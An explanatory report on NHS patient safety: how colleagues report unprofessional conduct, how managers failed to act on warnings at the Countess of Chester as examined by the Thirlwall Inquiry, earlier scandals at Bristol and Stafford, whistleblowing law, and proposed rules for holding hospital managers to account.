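Bias is harder to rule out. Staff might report a woman for a tone they would tolerate from a man, or be quicker to report a physician from an ethnic minority. In the 2019 study, women operated on 19 per cent of the patients whose surgeon had no reports and 9 per cent of those whose surgeon had four or more. Women therefore seem to attract fewer reports, which is somewhat reassuring, but they might still be reported for milder conduct, and the comparison would not show this. The study did not record surgeons' race, and the 2024 study of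 35,120 physicians had no data on gender. Vanderbilt removes names before its coders read a report, but this does not prevent bias in a colleague's decision to file one.

Fear of retaliation distorts the reports in the other direction, because staff are less likely to report the people they fear most. Vanderbilt treats retaliation as egregious conduct and dealt with two cases in the early years. Webb and colleagues take the steady rise in reports as a sign of growing trust, but they accept that nobody knows how much goes unreported. In the Australian survey, the person behaving badly was usually senior to the victim, so reporting was often riskiest for the staff who had the most to report.

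Some physicians have complaints about anonymous reporting. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a 2025 survey of roughly 120 physicians about what American hospitals usually call their formal review of a doctor's competence. About 62 per cent said that hospitals applied the process inconsistently, and one wrote that doctors who brought in a lot of money were never reported. The survey was small and did not cover Vanderbilt's programmes, which keep early conversations separate from formal review. But a physician who has been through such a review elsewhere may not believe a messenger who says that the meeting is only a conversation.

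### Rude doctors and unsafe doctors

Most reports are about disrespectful or offensive communication, which accounted for 60 per cent of a sample of 120 Vanderbilt reports described in *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*. Among the 35,120 physicians in the national network, 7.2 per cent had a report about communication and 1.8 per cent had one about medical care. *A 360‐Degree View of Unprofessional Behaviours Between Nurses*, a 2026 analysis of the Australian programme, found that nurses identified a risk to patients in 34 per cent of the 799 critical messages they sent about colleagues.

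That third matters, and some rudeness is dangerous even when the reporter does not mention patients. When a surgeon shouts at people for speaking up, his colleagues are less likely to warn him next time. Patients' complaints may also reflect more than bedside manner. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints and Industry Payments for US Physicians* (2025) found that, among nearly 72,000 physicians, those with higher PARS scores were more likely to accept money from industry, although accepting it is not itself evidence of unsafe care.

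The larger gap is that reports and complaints can miss a courteous surgeon with poor technique. Colleagues may file no reports, and patients may rarely complain because they often cannot tell whether an infection was avoidable. Webb and colleagues advise department chairs to read the reports alongside clinical outcomes. Without that comparison, a hospital could spend years coaching surgeons for rudeness without identifying those who operate poorly.

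## When managers do not act on clinicians' warnings

A colleague's report protects patients only if someone with the authority to act on it does so. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, senior paediatricians warned managers for months that a nurse might be harming babies. The managers commissioned several reviews of the deaths, but did not call the police until almost two years after a doctor first noticed that the same nurse was repeatedly on duty when babies died. In the meantime, the hospital upheld her complaint against the doctors and told them to apologise to her.

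### Four ways to classify the same concern

A doctor with a suspicion like this can file an incident report, tell the ward manager or go straight to a director. What happens next depends heavily on how managers classify the concern, because each category has its own investigators, who ask different questions.

| Managers treat the concern as | Who looks into it | What they try to find out |
|---|---|---|
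| A patient safety incident | The hospital's safety team | Which working conditions made the harm likely |
| A safeguarding matter | A local authority officer and often the police | Whether this person may be a danger to children or vulnerable adults |
| A question of fitness to practise | The medical or nursing director, then the regulator | Whether the clinician is competent and safe |
| An employee's grievance | Human resources staff | Whether colleagues or managers treated the employee unfairly |

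An investigator can do any of these jobs well and still miss the danger. A safety team that finds a ward was short of nurses has not ruled out that somebody also harmed a patient. A grievance panel may be right that doctors spoke unkindly about a nurse, but it cannot determine how a baby died.

The concern also loses detail as it is passed up to the board. A consultant tells a director what worries him, the director summarises it for the other executives, and they summarise it again for the board. The board includes non-executive directors, part-time members from outside the hospital whose job is to challenge its managers. These directors may hear only that the hospital has had some deaths and is reviewing them.

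### The Countess of Chester, 2015 to 2018

The nurse was Lucy Letby. Juries in 2023 and 2024 convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and she is serving 15 whole-life prison terms. The government set up a public inquiry under a judge, Lady Justice Thirlwall, to examine what the hospital and outside bodies had done. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* came out on 15 September 2026. Its outline of events, together with evidence from the trials and the hearings, gives roughly this sequence:

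| Date | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2015 | Three babies died within two weeks. At a review, the unit's lead consultant, Stephen Brearey, noticed that Letby had been on duty each time, though he found it hard to suspect her. | Managers took no action concerning Letby. |
| October 2015 | After further deaths, Brearey raised the link again. | The ward manager thought it was a coincidence, because the causes of death differed. |
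| February 2016 | A review with a neonatologist from Liverpool did not explain all the deaths. Brearey asked the medical and nursing directors for an urgent meeting. | The meeting took place in May. |
| April–May 2016 | Brearey told the directors about his concerns in person. | The ward manager had already moved Letby from nights to days. The directors left her on the unit. |
| 23–25 June 2016 | Two of three newborn triplets died on successive days. Brearey telephoned the manager on call and asked her to take Letby off duty. | The manager refused, and Letby worked the next day. |
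| Late June 2016 | Consultants suggested calling the police. | The medical director replied that action was under way and that the emails must stop. |
| July 2016 | The board held an extraordinary meeting. | The unit stopped taking the most premature babies, and managers moved Letby to an office job. |
| September–November 2016 | The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health visited and recommended a detailed review of each death. A neonatologist who then read the case notes thought four deaths needed forensic review. | The executives did not call the police. |
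| September 2016–January 2017 | Letby filed a grievance about her treatment. | The hospital upheld it and told the consultants to apologise. |
| March–May 2017 | The consultants kept pressing for a police investigation. | The hospital wrote to the police in May, and they announced an investigation that month. |
| July 2018 | Police arrested Letby for the first time. | |

Because of the grievance, the hospital handled the paediatricians' concerns about babies as a staff-relations matter. In January 2017 the chief executive told the paediatricians to draw a line under the matter, and the following month all seven signed a letter of apology to Letby. By then the hospital saw the doctors' conduct as the problem, and any of them who raised the subject again risked seeming to harass a colleague whom it had already vindicated.

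Judith Moritz and colleagues reported for the BBC in 2023 that both outside reviews had recommended further investigation of some of the deaths, but that this recommendation did not reach the board. According to the records they saw, the medical director told a board meeting in January 2017 that the unit's problems were with leadership and timely intervention. The former medical director responded that he had wanted the reviews so that the hospital could tell parents what had happened to their children.

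### The convictions and the police investigations

The inquiry did not examine whether Letby was guilty. The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Thirlwall had been clear that it was not her role to review the convictions, the legal process or the court evidence (Department of Health and Social Care, *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry*, 2026).

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases back to the courts, is reviewing the case of Lucy Letby, whose lawyers say she was wrongly convicted. The commission's *Chair's statement on Lucy Letby application review* dates their preliminary application to 3 February 2025 and the first experts' reports to 31 March. In February 2025, a panel of doctors led by the Canadian neonatologist Shoo Lee announced that it had found no medical evidence of deliberate harm.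 The commission published its timeline in February 2026 to prevent misunderstandings about how long the review was taking, a step that The Justice Gap called unprecedented.

Ham (2026) reports in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the commission was still considering the case in September 2026. Police were at the time investigating the hospital for corporate manslaughter and three former senior managers for gross negligence manslaughter. They had also arrested one person on suspicion of perverting the course of justice.

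Prosecutors decided in January 2026 not to charge Letby over further deaths and collapses at Chester and at Liverpool Women's Hospital. RTÉ reported that Cheshire police took the rare step of disagreeing in public because they believed their evidence met the standard for charges. The families of six babies challenged the decision, but an independent prosecutor upheld it, according to LBC.

### Thirlwall's finding on safeguarding

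Safeguarding means the duties and procedures for protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse or neglect. English hospitals had these procedures in 2015, and they covered allegations against staff. Thirlwall found a "complete failure" at every level to use them. She wrote that "suspicion is enough" to use the procedures, but that nobody seems to have thought they applied when a member of staff was suspected of deliberate harm.

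The managers needed only to notice that several senior paediatricians suspected a nurse of harming babies and to pass that on to people who could investigate, without deciding whether the doctors were right. The executives spent months seeking a level of certainty that the procedures did not require and that reviews of case notes were unlikely to provide.

Cooper told Parliament that Thirlwall also criticised two outside bodies. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, had failed to consider the data and ask the right questions. The Royal College should have known as soon as the hospital engaged it that this was a matter for the police. Thirlwall described an "exercise in spin" to avoid calling the police, and found it reprehensible that parents were kept uninformed for years.

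Thirlwall concluded that earlier action would have saved some of the babies. That conclusion depends on Letby's convictions and would not hold if a court overturned them. The safeguarding finding would still stand, because managers had a duty to act on the suspicion whether or not Letby was guilty. Senior managers had asked Thirlwall to pause the inquiry while the commission considered Letby's case. Patient Safety Learning reports that she refused, saying her report would describe a total failure of safeguarding whatever the outcome.

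### The managers' account

In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 13 September 2024* (2024), a barrister for the senior managers argued that "concerns were not ignored", since the hospital had commissioned a number of investigations, and pointed out that critics accused the managers both of lacking curiosity and of ordering too many reviews. The barrister also argued that it was rational not to jump to the conclusion that one person was killing babies, because experience suggested that a rise in deaths would have several interacting causes.

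This is the systems approach, and as a statement about probability it is sound. The unit had usually seen two or three deaths a year, and in 2015 it had eight. If deaths occur independently at an average of 2.5 a year, the chance of eight or more in one year is

1 − e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2! + … + 2.5⁷/7!) ≈ 0.004,

or about one in 235. That looks damning for a single hospital. But the Nuffield Trust's *Report for the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2025) covers 120 other NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, with maternity and neonatal units. If each had one unit of this kind, chance alone would produce a cluster as large as Chester's somewhere in England about every two years. Real clusters should be more common still, because some units go through spells of short staffing or admit sicker babies. A manager who knew only the number of deaths would be right to think murder very unlikely.

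The paediatricians were relying on more than the number of deaths, though. They thought the babies had collapsed without the usual warning signs and had responded oddly to resuscitation, and they had noticed which staff were present. More importantly, the managers were treating two decisions as one. Working out why the babies died could reasonably take months and cover every possible cause, but the managers needed to decide immediately whether Letby should keep caring for babies in the meantime. Even a small chance that the doctors were right was enough reason to take her off those duties.

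### The proposed protocol for suspected deliberate harm

Thirlwall made 17 recommendations, and the most relevant here would make managers take those decisions separately. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, she asks NHS England to issue a one-page Suspicion of Deliberate Harm Protocol by 31 March 2027. It would tell managers that:

- it does not matter whether they believe the concern, or whether the person raising it is sure;
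- they must act immediately on any concern that someone raises in good faith;
- they may take no further action only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that judgement;
- pending an investigation, they will probably need to move the suspected person in order to protect patients.

Every NHS hospital employment contract would require staff to follow the protocol, so a manager who did not act on a warning would breach their contract. All staff and board members would also have safeguarding training that covers deliberate harm by colleagues. The government promised a full response to the recommendations but had not adopted the protocol when the report came out.

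The protocol would fit awkwardly with the Being fair tool, which managers can use only after a systems-based review and which leaves intent to harm until its third step. That order is sensible for a drug error, but in a case of suspected murder it could leave the suspect on the ward during the review, as happened in Chester until July 2016. Hospitals will need to tell managers plainly that the protocol comes first.

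A threshold this low will catch innocent people. Nobody knows how often such suspicions are true, but if it were one time in fifty, a hospital would move 49 innocent staff for every dangerous one. That may be worth it if the move is brief, paid and confidential, and if colleagues understand that it does not imply guilt. It would be much harder to defend if the innocent staff returned to gossip and damaged careers, and colleagues who had seen that happen might become reluctant to raise concerns.

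The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, shows the danger of treating a coincidence as near-proof of guilt. A court sentenced her to life imprisonment in 2003 after hearing that the chance of her being on duty at so many deaths and emergencies by coincidence was only one in 342 million. Statisticians later showed that the calculation was badly wrong, and another court acquitted her in 2010. Her hospital would still have been right to move her while somebody competent investigated.

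Some of Thirlwall's other recommendations would give investigators better evidence. She recommends electronic records of everyone who opens an insulin store, and cameras on the stores until biometric locks are in place. Boards would monitor all deaths of babies and children, and staff would have a set route for reporting worrying trends to senior management. The access records can help clear a nurse as easily as incriminate one, and they would be made before anyone had formed a suspicion that they might feel bound to defend.

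### What the inquiry criticised in "no blame"

Lowden (2026), in *Thirlwall Inquiry*, lists the NHS's "no blame" culture among the wider failings that Thirlwall identified, alongside weaknesses in employment contracts and regulation. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan, Thirlwall is concerned that parts of the NHS have become so intent on avoiding blame and finding system failures that they are reluctant to hold individuals to account, and that decades of talk about openness and learning have not prevented repeated failures. The firm says she does not want to go back to punishing honest errors.

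Chester fits this criticism only partly. The managers preferred explanations in which nobody was guilty, and they were slow to confront a possible crime. But the hospital was willing to find fault with the paediatricians. People who spoke up had to apologise, the opposite of what advocates of a no-blame culture describe. The nurse under suspicion was protected from blame, and the executives were too, for years.

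The case is also a poor guide to ordinary errors. No version of just culture excuses deliberate harm, and the first step in James Reason's decision tree is to establish whether the person intended the action and, if so, its result. Even so, Bevan Brittan draws the broader lesson from the inquiry that generally only human error should be spared personal sanctions, which would leave at-risk behaviour open to discipline. David Marx, who devised that category, would have managers coach the person instead. A nurse who skips an unreliable barcode scanner could therefore be treated more harshly because of an unrelated murder case.

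### Chris Ham's objection

Chris Ham, a former chief executive of the King's Fund, a health think tank, has served on several NHS boards. He noticed that Thirlwall severely criticises the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director but does not hold the board responsible. Under the NHS code of governance, the board takes "final and definitive responsibility" for failures in the quality of care. The board discussed the deaths several times, and at the extraordinary meeting in July 2016 it seems to have accepted the executives' proposals.

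One non-executive director, a former chief executive of a local council, objected. He told the nursing director that Letby could be a risk to patients even if she worked under supervision. The other members apparently sided with the chair, who thought the executives were doing enough and that the police were not needed yet. This weakens any defence that nobody could have seen the problem at the time, since a part-time director without clinical training saw it.

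Ham suggests that the board's decision may have affected other babies and their families. The decision certainly prolonged the families' wait for the truth. But Letby did not return to the neonatal unit after the summer of 2016, so the failures that mattered most for the babies' safety came earlier, when doctors were warning managers and directors one at a time. That may be partly why Thirlwall concentrated on the executives. The timing doesn't excuse the board, which then let ten more months pass.

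Ham sympathises with non-executives, who typically work three or four days a month and depend on the executives for information. Most have no clinical background. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* notes that those at the Countess included accountants and people from business, and that the hospital's annual reports strongly emphasised finance. Ham would recruit more clinicians to boards, train members to interpret clinical data and expect them to visit wards. He ranks these changes to boards above changing the national bodies. Thirlwall puts more weight on regulating individual managers.

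### Bristol, 20 years earlier

Ham points out that earlier inquiries, including the one into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, did criticise boards. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, became worried that too many babies were dying and began collecting figures on the results. Senior colleagues and managers did not welcome his figures, and the operations went on until 1995. By the time Ian Kennedy's public inquiry reported in 2001, Bolsin had moved to Australia. The inquiry found that between 30 and 35 more babies had died from 1991 to 1995 than a typical English unit would have lost.

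Kennedy found that too few people held too much power and that nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring the quality of surgery. He wrote that the story was not about bad people, and he wanted less blame in the NHS. One of his recommendations would have protected staff from discipline if they reported a serious event within 48 hours, unless they had committed a crime.

Giving immunity to staff who report problems does not make managers act on their warnings. Kennedy hoped that staff would speak up once they no longer feared punishment, but Bolsin had already spoken up, and the paediatricians in Chester later did too. In both hospitals, people who could have acted on the warning preferred a more comfortable explanation.

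The warnings at Chester were also harder to handle because the paediatricians could protect the babies only by naming a colleague. Bolsin, by contrast, had outcome figures for a group of operations, which the hospital could have stopped without accusing anyone of a crime.

### Why leaders miss warnings

In *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (2014), Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues give the best-known account of how leaders handle bad news. They drew on about 300 interviews, more than 650 hours of observation, board minutes and staff surveys, and distinguished problem-sensing from comfort-seeking behaviour. Problem-sensing leaders look for weaknesses by combining formal data with unannounced ward visits and casual conversations, and they treat complaints as information. Comfort-seeking leaders look for reassurance that all is well. They rely on a narrow set of measures,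 worry about how the hospital looks from outside, and may dismiss staff who raise concerns as whiners or troublemakers.

Chester shows that a hospital can commission one review after another, and so seem to be sensing problems, without acting on what the reviews find. A useful check is whether any result would change what the leaders do next. The Chester reviews recommended further investigation of particular deaths, but the executives treated them as grounds for moving on. The barrister's two criticisms, too little curiosity and too many reviews, are therefore compatible.

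The research is observational and mostly qualitative. Dixon-Woods and colleagues did not show that patients are safer under problem-sensing leaders. It is also easy to call leaders comfort-seeking once a disaster has come to light. A board that vigorously followed up a warning that proved false might have looked paranoid.

Formal reporting channels can add to the difficulty. For *Making soft intelligence hard* (2018), Graham Martin and colleagues interviewed 165 people at three teaching hospitals in two countries. Leaders valued formal channels because they were fair and produced evidence. But staff often held back a vague worry until they could prove it, because they feared what a formal complaint would set off. The most useful warnings tend to be vague because they come early. Brearey's warning was vague for months, and Thirlwall's protocol addresses this problem by making the speaker's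 uncertainty irrelevant.

Written evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry describes how local NHS leaders can also come to work in a culture of blame and fear, which gives boards a reason to maintain an appearance of success and hide problems from the national bodies above them. Lucian Leape made the same argument about doctors and nurses in 1994, writing that punishment taught them to conceal their errors. If he was right, treating managers more harshly could also lead them to conceal more, at least about failures they can hope to keep quiet.

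### What whistleblowing law protects

British law protects workers who raise concerns mainly through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. A worker must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to someone's health or safety. An employer may not dismiss the worker or treat them badly for speaking up, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation.

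The Act does not require the employer to investigate the concern, so it would not have obliged anyone in Chester to move Letby or call the police. It lets the person who spoke up claim damages after the harm is done, and they may wait years for the money. For example, Susan Gilby, who became chief executive of the same hospital in 2018, left in 2022 after complaining about the chair's behaviour. An employment tribunal ruled in 2025 that the hospital had unfairly forced her out.

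Another gap in protection matters when a warning becomes a personnel dispute, because tribunals distinguish between what a worker disclosed and how they disclosed it. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), an auditor had raised legitimate concerns, and her employer dismissed her over the way she had criticised a colleague when raising them. The Court of Appeal accepted that this was not a dismissal for whistleblowing, although the tribunal had found it unfair on other grounds. It is hard for a doctor to tell a manager that a particular nurse may be killing babies without criticising the nurse, so a hospital that wants to act against the doctor can nearly always find something to object to in the tone of the warning.

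### Freedom to Speak Up guardians

Since 2016, NHS trusts in England have had to appoint a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, a member of staff who helps colleagues raise concerns and tries to make sure they get a response. The scheme followed a review by Robert Francis, who had led the inquiry into Mid Staffordshire. Guardians can take a concern to the chief executive or the board, and outside the trust if necessary, but they do not normally investigate concerns themselves and cannot order a director to act.

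Guardians recorded more than 38,000 cases in 2024–25, up from about 32,000 the year before. The rise could mean that staff trust guardians more, that they have more to complain about, or that their own managers are not acting on their concerns. Fewer than one in five cases in 2023–24 involved patient safety. Staff wellbeing and bad behaviour by colleagues were much more common subjects. In about 4 per cent of cases, people said that they had suffered for speaking up.

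Aled Jones and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts closely. The role varied widely between trusts, and many guardians had too little time for it. The study did not measure whether patients were safer where guardians were better supported, and there is no good evidence on this from elsewhere.

Surveys suggest that persuading staff to speak up is no longer the main obstacle. In the 2024 NHS Staff Survey, about 62 per cent of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address their concern. Neither figure had improved from the year before.

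In July 2025 the government announced that it would close the National Guardian's Office, which trains guardians and publishes their figures. Trusts would keep their own guardians, but those guardians would lose an independent body to turn to when a chief executive ignored a concern. The paediatricians in Chester were able to raise their warning with executives themselves, and a guardian would probably have taken it to the same people.

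## Rules that hold hospital leaders to account

A doctor or nurse in England who fails patients badly can lose the right to practise. No regulator has the same power over hospital managers unless they are also doctors or nurses. Ian Kennedy's inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol recommended a regulator for managers in 2001. The following year, ministers introduced a code of conduct for managers but left hospitals to enforce it. Most of the stronger rules were a response to a later scandal at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands.

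### Stafford Hospital, 2005 to 2009

Between 2005 and early 2009, staff at a hospital run by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust often left patients in soiled sheets or put food and water out of their reach. Receptionists with no clinical training decided how urgently people arriving at the emergency department needed help. Gillian Astbury, a 66-year-old with diabetes, died in April 2007 after staff failed to give her insulin.

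Robert Francis, the barrister who led two inquiries into the hospital, traced much of this to decisions about money. The board wanted the hospital to become a foundation trust, a status that gave financially sound hospitals more freedom from central control. In 2006–07 the board set out to save £10 million, about 8 per cent of turnover, and cut more than 150 posts when the wards were already short of nurses. The directors did not properly assess how this would affect patients.

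Hospitals had to deal with nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and nurses told Francis they feared for their jobs if patients waited longer. One of them, Helene Donnelly, described colleagues falsifying the times. In 2013 the nursing regulator struck off two of the emergency department's senior nurses over false records. No equivalent body could examine the managers who had pressed staff to meet the target.

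The directors had warnings. In 2007 a published comparison of hospitals showed 27 per cent more deaths at Stafford than expected for the patients it treated. Managers attributed this to staff miscoding the records. Monitor, the body that vetted foundation trusts, approved the hospital in February 2008, a few weeks before another regulator began investigating its death rate.

Newspapers reported that poor care had killed between 400 and 1,200 people. Francis thought it unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from such statistics. The newspapers' figure has much the same weakness as the 98,000 deaths in *To Err Is Human*, because nobody had established that better care would have saved the patients counted. The accounts of individual patients and their families are much stronger evidence.

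### What Francis and Berwick recommended

Francis published his public inquiry report in February 2013. He found that the board had put targets, finances and foundation status ahead of acceptable care, and had not listened to patients or staff. He also criticised the regional and national bodies above it. He did not want scapegoats, because removing a few people might create the illusion that the problem was solved.

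Several of his 290 recommendations were nevertheless about individuals. He wanted a common code of conduct for senior managers, and a test that would disqualify directors who seriously broke it. If that seemed inadequate, he suggested a separate regulator for managers. He also proposed criminal liability where a breach of fundamental standards of care killed or seriously harmed a patient. Eleven years later, the Professional Standards Authority (2024), which oversees the health regulators, wrote that the recommendation on a common code had still not taken full effect, despite several attempts.

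The government also asked Don Berwick, an American paediatrician and a leading advocate of the systems approach, for advice. His group reported in August 2013 and told the NHS to "abandon blame as a tool". Berwick argued that most staff want to do good work and that fear makes safety and improvement harder. He accepted numerical targets but warned against letting them displace patient care. Stafford is a good example, because nurses who feared missing the waiting-time target had falsified the figures, which concealed the problem from anyone relying on them.

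Berwick's group also asked for a new crime of wilful or reckless neglect or mistreatment, which it expected prosecutors to use very rarely, so the two reports are less opposed than people sometimes suggest. They differ mainly on what would make someone guilty, which depended partly on whether the patient came to serious harm in Francis's proposal and on the person's state of mind in Berwick's. David Marx had drawn the same distinction when he objected to hospitals that disciplined nurses according to the harm that followed. The government chose Berwick's version for individuals.

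Of the four main measures since then, two were still unfinished in the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it tests | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit and proper person test (2014, revised 2023) | Board directors, including non-executives | Character, competence, and any part in serious misconduct or mismanagement | The hospital | The director cannot hold that post |
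| Wilful neglect offences (2015) | Paid care workers and care organisations | Ill-treatment or wilful neglect | A criminal court | Up to five years in prison, or a fine for an organisation |
| Barring scheme (planned) | Board-level directors and their direct reports in NHS bodies | Serious misconduct | The Health and Care Professions Council | A ban from senior NHS management |
| Public Office (Accountability) Bill (before Parliament) | Public authorities and officials | Candour towards inquiries, and honesty towards the public | A criminal court, for the new offences | Criminal penalties |

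### The fit and proper person test

Since November 2014, NHS hospitals have had to make sure that each director is of good character, has the necessary skills and experience, and is well enough to do the job. They must also exclude anyone who has taken part in serious misconduct or mismanagement at a healthcare provider. This ban covers mismanagement that broke no law, and it originally extended to directors who were merely "privy to" it.

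The test's weakness is that the hospital applies it, usually through its chair, who may have supported the decisions in question. The Care Quality Commission checks whether the hospital has followed a proper process and can take action against the hospital, but it does not rule on whether a director is fit. One hospital's decision also does not bind the next hospital. Under the original rules, a director could negotiate to leave with a bland reference, and the next employer might never learn what had happened.

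In 2018 ministers asked the barrister Tom Kark to review the test in response to an inquiry into Liverpool Community Health, another trust that had cut costs in pursuit of foundation status and harmed patients. Kark reported in 2019 that the test neither ensured that directors were fit nor stopped unfit ones from moving around the NHS. He recommended standards of competence for all directors, a central database of their records, compulsory references, and a body that could bar people for serious misconduct. He also wanted to remove the words "privy to", since a director might know about misconduct without being able to prevent it.

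NHS England introduced a revised test in September 2023. Hospitals now assess every board member each year and record the result in a national staff database. When a board member leaves, the hospital must write a standard reference that includes relevant disciplinary findings and unfinished investigations, even if no new employer has asked for one. This makes it harder for board members to leave without these matters being recorded. But the hospital still decides whether a board member passes the test, and ministers had rejected Kark's proposal for a body that could bar people.

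### Why wilful neglect rarely reaches the boardroom

The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 created two offences. The first applies to care workers who ill-treat or wilfully neglect someone in their care, whether or not the patient is harmed. Neglect is wilful if the worker knows they are failing the patient, or does not care whether they are. In 2023 a court jailed a nurse and a colleague who had sedated patients on a stroke unit in Blackpool to keep them quiet.

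Managers and directors also count as care workers under the Act. But a prosecutor must show that the accused had care of the particular patient, which would be difficult if the accused were a finance director who had never met the patient.

The second offence applies to organisations. Prosecutors must prove that someone working for the organisation ill-treated or wilfully neglected a patient, that the way the organisation managed its work was a gross breach of its duty of care, and that without that breach the ill-treatment or neglect would have been less likely. Suppose a board cuts a ward's staff until one nurse has to feed 20 frail patients. Some of them go hungry, but the nurse has not wilfully neglected them, because she was busy feeding the others. The organisation has therefore not committed this offence either. Worse understaffing makes the organisation harder to convict, because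 staff can more easily show that they did all they could. Prosecutors would have to turn to other laws, such as those on health and safety or corporate manslaughter.

### A barring list instead of a register

In July 2025 the government revived Kark's most contentious proposal, a power to ban senior managers for serious misconduct. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health bosses won't be rewarded for failure under new regulations* announced that the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates paramedics, physiotherapists and 13 other professions, would hold this power. *Leading the NHS* (2025), the government's response to a public consultation, gives the details.

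A professional register lists everyone who may do a job. People must show they are qualified before joining, and they lose the right to practise if the regulator removes them. A barring list names only the people who may not do the job, so anyone else can apply. A register can therefore keep out someone who lacks the skills, while a barring list excludes people only after the regulator has upheld a complaint against them.

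The government chose a barring list over a register because managers have no common training. A hospital board may include a nurse, an accountant and a retired business executive, and no single qualification would suit them all. A register would also need some way to admit thousands of existing managers who lacked the new qualification. The government estimated that a barring scheme covering about 25,000 managers would cost £5–10 million to set up and at most £2.75 million a year (£110 per manager) to run. The scheme will start with a much smaller group, board-level directors and the people who report directly to them.

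In the online consultation, 92 per cent of all respondents and 79 per cent of the managers who responded wanted some form of regulation. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of what managers in general think. Individuals slightly preferred a barring list, while organisations slightly preferred a register. Some organisations objected that the HCPC would have to choose between ending a career and doing nothing.

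Several important points remained open in the 2025 response:

- the exact threshold for a ban, though it cites Kark's examples of criminal offences, dishonesty, and deliberate bullying or harassment;
- whether the HCPC could give warnings or impose conditions;
- whether it could suspend a manager during an investigation;
- whether it would publish its decisions.

The power to suspend matters most for patients because, if the HCPC lacks it, a manager under investigation could move to another hospital and work there until the case ends. Managers would need protection too, and the response says anyone on the list must be able to appeal to an independent court, generally the High Court.

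The government planned a three-month consultation on the draft law, then a debate in Parliament in the second half of 2026. The HCPC would aim to start the scheme within 12 months of the law being made. In September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026) still listed the scheme among its "plans". Even if Parliament approves the law promptly, the first bans are unlikely before late 2027.

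### Candour as a personal duty

Thirlwall, who reported on the Countess of Chester in September 2026, also wanted to stop managers dismissed for serious misconduct from taking other NHS jobs. According to Ham, she recommended changing the managers' code of conduct to put patients first and giving each manager a duty of candour to patients and colleagues. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how NHS treatment infected patients with HIV and hepatitis, had already recommended a personal duty for senior leaders, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry.

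The existing legal duty of candour falls on the hospital as an organisation. Doctors and nurses also have a personal duty under their professional standards, but a chief executive from a business background does not. Extending the duty to include candour with colleagues would be an important change, because a board can only challenge what its executives tell it, as the Chester case showed.

A duty of this kind needs a penalty, and the barring list is the obvious candidate. The government supports candour as part of the professional standards for managers. Respondents to its consultation also overwhelmingly supported a statutory duty for leaders to record, consider and respond to every concern about care, but the government has declined to create one. *Leading the NHS* argues that such a duty would be hard to enforce and might damage openness. This worry is reasonable, because a manager who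 could break the law by overlooking one complaint among hundreds might spend more time documenting replies than fixing problems on wards. Thirlwall's protocol for suspected deliberate harm avoids most of this problem because it covers only the gravest concerns.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would go further in one respect. Its nickname refers to the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool football supporters and the police cover-up that followed. According to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026), the Bill would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and to assist them. Authorities would also have to adopt codes of ethical conduct. Breaching the duty of candour or misleading the public could be a crime.

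Lawless (2026) reported in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons passed the Bill unanimously on 14 July and that the House of Lords was expected to approve it within weeks. The Bill had still not become law on 29 October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

The Bill's duty of candour would apply mostly after the harm has been done. An executive who misled a public inquiry could face prosecution, but inquiries tend to begin years after the first warning. Thirlwall's proposed duty would apply from the first conversation with a worried doctor or a bereaved parent, when there may still be time to protect other patients.

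### Directors who move on

There seems to be no public count of directors who have lost their posts for failing the fit and proper person test. Any count would be hard to interpret, because directors in trouble often resign before the hospital reaches a verdict. A low number could also mean the test deters unfit people from applying, or that hospitals seldom enforce it.

Individual cases suggest enforcement was weak. A chief executive in Devon left her post in 2014 after an employment tribunal found in favour of two whistleblowers who had reported nepotism. A London trust later hired her and made her acting chief executive. In 2017 she pleaded guilty to fraud involving payments at her previous hospital. In 2018 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman criticised the Care Quality Commission's handling of concerns about her fitness. Ham notes that the chief executive at Chester also moved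 to another NHS leadership role.

Hospitals may rehire such people because they know too little about them, a problem that compulsory references address. But some respondents to the government's consultation described managers getting jobs through "knowing the right people". A candid reference has little effect on an employer who has already decided to overlook it, whereas a ban would prevent the employer from hiring the manager.

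But the ban would have gaps. At first it would cover only NHS bodies, so a barred manager could still run a private hospital. The scheme Wes Streeting announced as health secretary also covers only serious misconduct, so a hospital could still hire a manager whom another hospital had dismissed for incompetence. Streeting had said the plan would stop the "revolving door" for managers sacked for "misconduct or incompetence".

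### Clinicians who become managers

Many senior managers already answer to a professional regulator. An NHS trust's executive directors must include a registered doctor and a registered nurse or midwife. A medical director could therefore face two investigations into the same decision, one by the General Medical Council and one by the HCPC. Clinicians who might otherwise go into management worry about this "double jeopardy".

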